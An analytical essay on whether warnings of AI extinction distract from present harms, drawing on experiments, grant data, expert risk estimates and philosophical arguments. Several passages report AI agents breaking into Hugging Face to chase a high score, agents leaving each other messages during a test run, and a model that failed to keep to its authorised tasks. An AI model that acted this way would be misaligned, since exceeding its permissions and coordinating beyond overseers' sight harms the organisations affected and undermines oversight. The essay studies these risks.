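The distraction argument became popular in the spring of 2023. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by asking people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. *Nature* published its editorial in June, and Price and Connelly (2023) soon objected to it in *Nature and the Machines*.

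A *Nature* editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also argued that talk of extinction lets a rather uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

A race between countries could do great harm, but it isn't a distraction. A risk of extinction would also normally strengthen the case for regulating an industry, so it is odd to say that it weakens it. The claim makes sense if politicians decide they must get this technology before their rivals do, and come to see regulation as a delay. This could happen, but only if they take the promise of power more seriously than the warning.

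*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argues that people should talk about present harms as well, a common reply from the safety side. Most critics would agree, but they doubt that both subjects will get a fair share of attention in practice.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument more formally. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
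2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while asking to regulate themselves.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians concentrate their proposed laws on future AI.

If the talk has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about existential risk is happening, whether that talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have both attracted the money and made more people afraid. AI executives may not owe their influence over policy to such talk either, since tobacco and energy companies also had a great deal of influence and usually played down the dangers of their products.

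They have less evidence about how companies steer discussion. Their main example is from February 2024, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. On lawmaking, they point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one meant to prevent catastrophes.

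These replies show that the argument lacks evidence, not that it is false. We can learn little from one embarrassing product about what companies tell ministers in private. Even if ChatGPT explains most of the investment, frightening headlines may also have contributed. The authors aren't neutral either, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of extinction could cause some distraction from other problems, because the two kinds of risk may call for different work. For example, paying people to remove biased and abusive material from a company's training data might do nothing to keep a future system under control.

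### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

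In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, some people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would sound alike.

Everybody then rated various harms and benefits of AI. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing them. The second asked how likely they were within ten years and how great their impact would be, and the third asked all of these questions. This is how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of present harms:

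| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | less than 0.01 |
| May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024 (4,800 Americans) | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
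| June 2024 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June 2024 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05, but anyone who runs enough tests will get some values that low by luck. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all were false, three or four would probably pass at that level. They therefore adjusted their p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

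The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Six of the seven changes were increases, though only the first was clearly more than chance.

The critics' only support comes from the May experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and that alone is not a good reason to dismiss the result. But the effect did not appear again in June, when more people took part and each of them rated every statement. Earlier participants had rated only a random selection.

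The published figures for June are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall among Americans looks unlikely. No Britons took part in June, so the experiment can't rule out an effect on them.

People in all the groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Human extinction would be worse than a biased recruitment program, so perhaps people weren't really imagining extinction when they answered, or the scale was too short to show the difference.

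When the study came out, Arvind Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, after seeing campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics benefit from each other's work even though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

Warnings about extinction may not be very effective. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least promising theme for getting people to act in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most promising.

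### Hearings, budgets and front pages

Someone who reads five headlines once and answers questions straight afterwards can easily add another worry, but newspapers have limited front-page space and foundations have limited money. In 2023 Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. If they are right, months of coverage of extinction risk could change what editors and politicians do even if readers still care just as much about wrongful arrests.

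Whether talk of extinction crowds out other problems depends on whether the total amount of attention grows. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a warning about extinction, it devotes four hearings a year to that risk. If it still holds only ten in total, present harms get six. But if the warning makes AI seem important enough for the committee to hold 16, present harms get 12. Their share falls from 100 to 75 per cent, but they get more hearings than before.

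In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs of crowding out in policy, internet searches, social media followings and grants. Searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias had risen since the warnings of that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Grunewald's findings.

The evidence from the British summit at Bletchley Park was less reassuring, because three of its four discussions of risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said beforehand that national governments and existing international bodies could better handle problems such as bias.

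Some of the clearest figures are for grants from the Ford Foundation, a large American charity. In 2021 it gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

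Grunewald considers each piece of evidence weak, and he acknowledges being closer to the safety researchers than to their critics. Interest in almost everything to do with AI was growing in 2023, so present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, and his figures end too early to show a slow change. Policy can also change quickly, as it did in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

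A better test would be to follow the same newspapers, committees and foundations for several years. September 2026 would be a good starting point, because Coxon's resignation suddenly put extinction on front pages and was unrelated to wrongful arrests or welfare benefits. Researchers could count stories about wrongful arrests and welfare benefits in the months before and after the resignation. They would have to allow for the outages and the encryption scare that autumn, which also took up space in the news.

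### Do warnings of extinction help AI companies?

Talk of apocalypse may attract investors, as Mark O'Connell argues, but politicians who think a product could end the world may restrict it. The effect on investors is plausible but hard to measure. Anthropic's shares rose during the encryption rumours of November 2026, but companies also attract money by promising to cure diseases or replace office workers, which they can do without mentioning extinction.

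Critics also think warnings give companies more influence over the rules. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Licences can protect large companies from competition, because complying can take a larger share of a small company's income. If it costs $5 million a year, a company with an annual income of $1 billion spends 0.5 per cent of it, while one with $10 million spends half. Altman did say the rules shouldn't burden small companies and open-source projects.

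He signed the statement on extinction later that month. In June, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of their planned AI law. This makes it harder to take the company's warnings at face value. A company can look responsible by talking about a distant danger, at little expense, while still fighting rules that would cost it money now.

California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk fits the critics' theory less well. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties, and to be able to shut those models down. A company that wanted politicians to focus on future catastrophes instead of present harms should have welcomed the bill. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Swoboda and colleagues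 note that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly out of concern for the state's AI companies.

Swoboda and colleagues mention another case that fits the theory poorly. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. If the allegation is true, the company was trying to suppress some warnings. The following year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

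In August 2026 OpenAI also announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

OpenAI probably didn't shelve the model to advertise it, because that would be an expensive form of publicity. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and another embarrassing incident could have cost the company far more than a delay. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the danger of another break-in seriously, but it is weaker evidence of what its executives believe about extinction.

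## Should an unproven catastrophe outweigh a documented harm?

Even if talk of extinction takes nothing away from other problems, a government with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on a disaster that may never happen. It could use the same money to help people who have lost their benefits or been jailed by mistake. Safety researchers often argue that the disaster would be so bad that even a small chance of it should carry great weight. Critics reply that this reasoning could justify spending money on almost anything.

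### Price's principle

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors already work this way, accepting many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

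Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned their managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol recommended a delay, NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

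NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards estimated the chance at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two crews in 135 shuttle flights, or one in 68, so the engineers were much closer.

Price thinks a technology that might kill everybody should meet a far stricter standard than the shuttle, and suggests commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, which he rounds to one in 10 million flights. But it isn't clear what counts as a flight for AI. If it means training one powerful model, and companies train 1,000 a year, the same rate gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year and about 1 per cent over a century, which few people would call safe. If a flight means a whole century of using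 AI, the standard is 100,000 times stricter.

Price accuses the editors of *Nature* of missing his principle altogether in their 2023 editorial, which dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Scientists as eminent as Stuart Russell had given the warnings, and Price argues that the editors should have dismissed them only if they were almost certain that Russell was wrong. He doubts that they had the expertise to be that certain, and calls the dismissal "little short of reckless".

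Price is right about the dismissal. However, the editors also wanted more discussion of present risks, which is compatible with his principle. The principle helps to decide whether a danger deserves attention, but not how much money it deserves. Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk.

Slowing down AI could also require a much greater sacrifice than delaying the *Challenger* launch, since NASA could have simply waited for a warmer day. A writer in New Humanist fears that frightened democracies will adopt emergency powers and rush laws through, and points out that even the European Union's AI Act, which went through a proper democratic process, has no expiry date to make lawmakers reconsider it.

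### Eighty million deaths or eight thousand

The usual way to compare a possible disaster with a certain harm is to multiply the number of people it would kill by the probability that it happens. For a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the result is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

The figure of 80 million deaths is an average over 99 cases in which the disaster doesn't happen and one in which everybody dies. It is still more than the number of people who die of all causes in a year, so anyone who accepts the 1 per cent estimate will probably put AI at or near the top of the world's problems.

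If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the same calculation gives 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on the world's roads every two or three days. Extinction would still deserve some attention, but many other problems would come first.

The disaster is the same in both sums, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on its probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from less than 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun's figure implies fewer than 800,000 expected deaths and Yampolskiy's implies nearly 8 billion.

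### Where the percentages come from

Some of the most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers answered a general question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some of the probability they gave may therefore be for futures in which people are alive but powerless. The mean answer was 16.2 per cent, far above the median of 5 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

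AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied. The survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts found researchers through journals and conferences in which those companies now publish less. The break-ins of 2026 can't explain the increase, because the researchers answered before they happened.

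The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked them to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article gives the median answers.

Evan Hubinger gave his figure that September. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he considers current models low-risk and worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His colleague Samuel Marks gave no number, but wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come "in the next few years" and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

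| Who | Outcome | By when | Probability (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 10 |
| AI experts, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10 per cent of people | 2030 | 0.3 |
| AI experts, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10 per cent of people | 2050 | 2 |
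| AI experts, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10 per cent of people | 2100 | 5 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10 per cent of people | 2030 | 0.1 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10 per cent of people | 2050 | 0.88 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 (median) | AI kills over 10 per cent of people | 2100 | 2.4 |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Over 10 |

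Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036 is more than 11 times the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even though extinction would also count as the second outcome. He knows far more than they do about what is happening inside Anthropic, but they have more practice at estimating probabilities and checking them against what happens.

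Some researchers at other companies agree with Hubinger or go further. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. But *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews by SMARTmania, notes that Palisade acknowledges the speakers are not representative. Palisade found them through its contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

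### Guesses that look like measurements

Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 per cent. He also told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports. Critics would agree that the figures are guesses. If a weather forecaster predicts a 10 per cent chance of rain on 100 different days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but we can't check a forecast of extinction this way.

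The answers also vary with the wording of the question. In the survey published in 2026, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating every occupation would take 56 years longer. If researchers are this inconsistent about dates, their estimates of the chance of extinction probably deserve wide margins of error too.

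Estimates of extinction risk also vary with the audience. The organisers of a debate at Harvard asked attendees a slightly different version of the extinction question, and the median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' 2023 figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the kind of person who chooses to attend.

A guess can start to look like an established fact if enough people repeat it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine tenths of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The middle nine tenths of human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published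 polls, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asked several chatbots would get the false impression that experts agree.

Price answers that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, as they did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had no large trials behind it. Doing nothing is also a choice. A minister who refuses to estimate the risk of extinction and spends nothing on it is acting as if the risk were very small. Rough guesses are therefore better than nothing, but nobody should multiply one by the world's 8 billion people and present the resulting death toll as a finding.

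### Pascal's mugging

In a short 2009 story by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger offers more. If Pascal simply multiplies values by probabilities and thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the man is honest, he has to hand over the wallet once the mugger promises more than a trillion times what is in it.

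Anyone who lets a tiny chance of an enormous loss decide everything is in the same position as the mugger's victim, and critics suspect safety researchers of acting like the mugger. Price accepts that this could be a problem for his principle in general, but says it has little to do with AI because the probabilities people give are "very far from tiny". He cites *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people. A commenter ranked its estimate about fourth highest of roughly 15. The superforecasters' estimate would have supported his point better, because they are among the less worried groups and still put the chance of a vast disaster this century at about one in 42.

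This is a good answer for a government deciding whether to take the danger seriously, but it is less helpful to someone deciding where to give £100. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the chance that her £100 will prevent it is tiny. That alone doesn't make the gift foolish, since people have good reasons to vote even though one vote hardly ever decides an election. But she needs some reason to think the money will help at all.

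People can also make enormous promises about AI. Bostrom himself told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock" for a great future, and enthusiasts expect it to cure diseases. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it would prevent 50 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean 500,000 expected deaths. That is far fewer than 80 million but far more than 8,000, so the answer again depends on which guess one believes.

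### How much should a speculative claim count?

The evidence for social harms is much stronger than the evidence for extinction risk. Official inquiries have documented Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal in detail. The case for extinction risk rests on a disputed argument, a set of opinions and a summer of break-ins in which nobody died. It seems reasonable to give the weaker claim less weight, but ordinary discounting may not reduce that weight as much as critics expect.

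Suppose a sceptic believes that the chance of extinction is one in a million. She then hears that surveyed researchers say 10 per cent. She is 99 per cent sure that they are talking nonsense, but allows a 1 per cent chance that they are right. Her new estimate is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

She has discounted almost all of what the researchers told her, yet her estimate has still risen about a thousandfold, to 8 million expected deaths. To keep the probability below two in a million, she would need to be about 99.999 per cent sure that the researchers were wrong. The calculation shows why Price asks dismissive experts whether they have realistically considered how likely they are to be mistaken.

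However, her 1 per cent is another guess. If she gave the same allowance to every group that predicted the end of the world, she would spend her life preparing for it. She has to decide how much each group deserves by looking at its arguments and its record. Safety researchers can point to agents that broke into companies in pursuit of a high score, which is better evidence than most such groups have. Those break-ins give some support to the early steps of the researchers' argument, but very little to the final step, that everybody dies.

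The critic Fearon asks how anybody can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that so many leading experts have signed warnings that the concerns deserve attention even from people who think them "probably unfounded". It also quotes Stuart Russell, who compares complacency about AI to driving towards a cliff in the hope of running out of petrol first. Russell's comparison assumes that the danger exists, which many critics dispute. Fearon's question also applies to precautions, since it is hard to know which ones would work against something nobody can describe.

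### Thorstad and the value of the future

Some philosophers also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. If humanity survives, trillions of people might live, so even 8 billion deaths would seem a small part of the loss. David Thorstad criticises this calculation in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), arguing that those people will exist only if humanity also survives every later danger.

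Suppose every century carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to have about five centuries on average, counting this one (1 ÷ 0.2). Halving the danger in this century alone raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so it gains

0.1 × 5 = 0.5 centuries

If the danger is only 1 per cent a century, halving it for this century raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point, but survival is now worth about 100 centuries. The gain is 0.005 × 100, which is again half a century. In this model, believing the world is more dangerous does not make halving this century's danger more valuable.

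The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 centuries, and halving the present risk gains about 100. Many people who worry about AI expect a dangerous transition followed by safety. Thorstad objects that they often assume such a large and lasting fall in risk when they need to argue for it.

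Thorstad's criticism does not affect the figure of 80 million, which counts only people alive today.

### Asking today's victims to wait

Comparing harms by expected deaths ignores who caused them and who suffered them. A driver who has injured a cyclist can't refuse to pay compensation because the money would save more lives in a malaria clinic. Likewise, compensation for the Dutch parents should not have to compete for money with research on extinction.

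Money for preventing the next scandal is different, because nobody has a claim to it yet. The worry here is that victims would never come first, because somebody can always describe a catastrophe larger than a mother's wrongful debt of a few thousand euros.

But she is one of the 8 billion. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, so is her own chance of dying in it, and she might reasonably want the government to address that as well as her debt. If the chance is one in a million, her risk is roughly that of driving a few hundred miles, and she would be right to feel insulted if officials told her to wait for help with her debt.

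### What the next pound buys

Governments choose where to spend the next £10 million, not between preventing all extinction and preventing all wrongful arrests. That choice depends on tractability, meaning how far extra effort would reduce each problem.

Suppose £10 million would pay for backup power for people who depend on medical equipment at home, and would save 50 lives. The same money could pay for research on keeping AI under control. To match the backup power in expected lives, the research would have to lower the chance of extinction by

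50 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about one in 160 million

That sounds like a very low bar, and safety researchers could reasonably say that good research easily clears it. But nobody can tell whether a particular project lowers the chance by one in 16 million, making it ten times better than the backup power, or by one in 1.6 billion, making it ten times worse. The project might even raise the chance by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner.

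The value of spending money on an extinction risk depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, rather than on the total chance of extinction. If nobody knows how to reduce a 10 per cent risk, its size is no reason to fund methods that don't work, although it may be a reason to look for new ones. Spending on a 0.1 per cent risk could be an excellent use of money if there is a cheap remedy.

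There is little evidence on how far effort would help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things went on as usual, but that only five did with practical safeguards. This suggests that they expect ordinary measures to help considerably, though the number would also fall if a risk dropped only from 11 to 9 per cent. Their definition of a catastrophe also included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. The five risks that stayed above 10 per cent included cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, which concern safety researchers, and unemployment and inequality, which concern their critics.

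The pace of AI development may matter more than any single safeguard. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 per cent if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. If these figures are right, and the slower pace itself causes the difference in risk, slowing down would prevent at least 64 million expected deaths (8 percentage points multiplied by 800 million people, a tenth of humanity). But a campaign to slow AI down may not succeed. In the survey published in 2026, as many researchers wanted faster progress as wanted slower, while 72 per cent wanted more safety research, so agreement on safety research may be easier to reach.

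The first measures against a problem are often the cheapest. Detroit's rule against arresting people on a face-recognition match alone costs very little, and so would printing a phone number on letters about benefit debts. Checking whether a laboratory's test machines have internet access costs almost nothing. A government that had neglected wrongful arrests would probably do best to start with a rule like Detroit's, and a laboratory that had never checked its test machines should do so before paying for more ambitious measures. Each would then have to reconsider what to spend money on next, because the cheapest remedy would already be in place.

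## Can ordinary failures add up to a catastrophe, and would the same measures help?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that enough ordinary harm from AI could end in an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual fear "decisive" risk, in which one extremely capable system does something abrupt and humanity never recovers. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

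People on both sides tend to treat AI's social harms and existential risk as separate subjects. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms that worry Gebru could add up to an existential catastrophe.

### How a society could run out of reserves

Suppose a country has 100 units of reserves, such as repair crews, savings and public trust in official advice. Each disruption uses up 10 units, and the country rebuilds 8 before the next one. Getting through a severe shock, such as a long blackout, would take 60 units. At first the country could manage that easily. After 20 rounds of disruption and rebuilding, it has just enough left, at 60 units. After 21 it has 58, and the same blackout would overwhelm it.

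All 21 disruptions were the same size, and the country got through each of them. It was like a power grid that has lost one line and still supplies everybody, but couldn't if it lost another. If the country had rebuilt 10 units after each disruption, it could have continued this way indefinitely. The danger therefore depends on how fast a society recovers as well as on how often things go wrong.

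Kasirzadeh thinks disruptions can also make each other worse. For example, people who have seen faked videos might distrust official messages, which would make a blackout harder for a government to manage. Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance is everywhere, fake news has made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals control networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

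This scenario doesn't require a superintelligence, which makes it easier to believe than the paper-clip machine. But Kasirzadeh does not show why the survivors could never rebuild. Gary Marcus complains of a similar gap in stories about rogue machines.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so trouble in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic is at least as good an example of recovery as of spread, since the world economy was growing again the next year and the same connections carried vaccines.

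Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share many of Kasirzadeh's worries. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust among the dangers that matter most if AI is a normal technology. But they think these dangers are unlikely to be existential. They also say her argument relies heavily on cyberattackers and other malicious actors, while they worry about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests.

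### A catastrophe caused by mediocre AI

In one short story about this kind of collapse, the AI is never very clever. A company called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99 per cent of the architects with a chatbot. A property developer uses it to design a block of flats, which has no boiler room, constant mould and grand steps that wheelchair users can't use. He still makes more money than he would have with human architects, so the idea spreads.

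Other industries get rid of their experts too. Airports lay off 90 per cent of their air traffic controllers, and those who remain spend their time correcting the AI's errors. Planes crash and blackouts become more common. Finally, the United States connects an AI warning system to its nuclear weapons, and the system mistakes some balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

The story's author says it is not a forecast and probably won't happen. For it to happen, AI would have to improve and people would have to become much more willing to accept it. The public already distrusts technology companies and would probably demand rules long before the end, so the plot also depends on a few billionaires whom voters can't stop. Even so, the author finds it more plausible than the usual stories of AI doom, because it requires much less capable AI. The AI also needn't be misaligned, since a friendly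 system that is bad at its job could do the same damage.

In this story, years of bad decisions weaken the society, but the war destroys it. A rule against connecting AI to nuclear weapons would have prevented the war, though people would still have suffered the mould, the plane crashes and the blackouts. Some accumulative stories may therefore have a decisive event that governments could guard against separately.

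### What would count as evidence?

A society can have many problems that never add up to a collapse, so a long list of harms is not evidence of accumulation. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to find the critical thresholds and work out which early warnings to look for, and she would like them to build computer simulations. She also says there is no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less plausible than decisive risk, but that isn't a high standard, since the case for decisive risk is also unproven.

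One possible warning sign is slower recovery. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, whom Kasirzadeh cites, described in 2009 how complex systems such as lakes often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers could check for something similar in society by measuring how long hospitals, payment systems and benefit offices take to recover from outages of similar size. If recovery took longer as organisations came to rely on AI, that would support Kasirzadeh's argument. Staff shortages or old equipment could also slow recovery, so it would help to compare organisations that adopted AI early with similar ones that waited.

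Past failures don't show such a trend. Spain restored its power faster in 2025 than parts of the United States did in 2003, but two blackouts with different causes are weak evidence. Some of the outages of November 2026 would be a better example if the unconfirmed theory that rushed patches caused them is correct. In that case, AI tools that find software flaws would have led to failures in services unrelated to those tools.

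Researchers could also ask whether institutions still correct their mistakes. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, and parliament later investigated its own part in it. Australia held a royal commission into Robodebt and is paying compensation. Both countries acted, though far too late for many victims. If societies were losing the ability to recover, similar scandals would last longer, or governments would ignore what investigations found. But researchers mostly know about scandals that somebody investigated, so the worst failures may be missing from the record.

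### Would it be enough to fix the people?

Many of these failures involved people who were careless, ignored a warning or trusted software too much. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has blamed some of the danger on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" about AI. Swoboda and colleagues turn this thought into what they call the argument from human frailty, where "frailty" covers limited knowledge, bias, recklessness, selfishness and the failings of whole organisations. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

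1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. There are already good reasons to reduce them, whatever one thinks about extinction.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

The argument is attractive because a government could act on it without settling the dispute about superintelligence. Training operators, checking software before release and punishing reckless companies would be worthwhile even if no machine ever escaped human control.

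Swoboda and colleagues accept that such work would reduce many serious risks, but they object to the last step, because people may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt that frailty is always necessary. Several research teams could each behave responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender could call the failure to foresee the combination a kind of frailty too, but by that standard almost any accident with any technology would count. The first premise would then be true by definition and would no longer help anyone decide what to fix.

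They add that humanity may get only one chance to control a superintelligence, and that people may be unable to overcome their failings in time. Hinton and Yann LeCun are both eminent experts, but they disagree so completely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both sides. Better management of the tests would very likely have prevented the attack. But OpenAI's staff found out that the agents were leaving each other messages and let the run continue. Someone who had thought hard about what cooperating agents might do would have been more likely to stop it, so studying an exotic scenario could have helped people avoid an ordinary mistake.

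The break-in also weakens the claim that there will be only one chance. Laboratories have now had several smaller failures to learn from, although they can't be sure that a much more capable system would fail in the same way.

### Attempts to join the two agendas

Before ChatGPT made the dispute famous, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing the debate into two camps was a mistake. Methods for making today's systems reliable and understandable may help with more powerful ones, and the rules governments adopt now will affect what they can do later.

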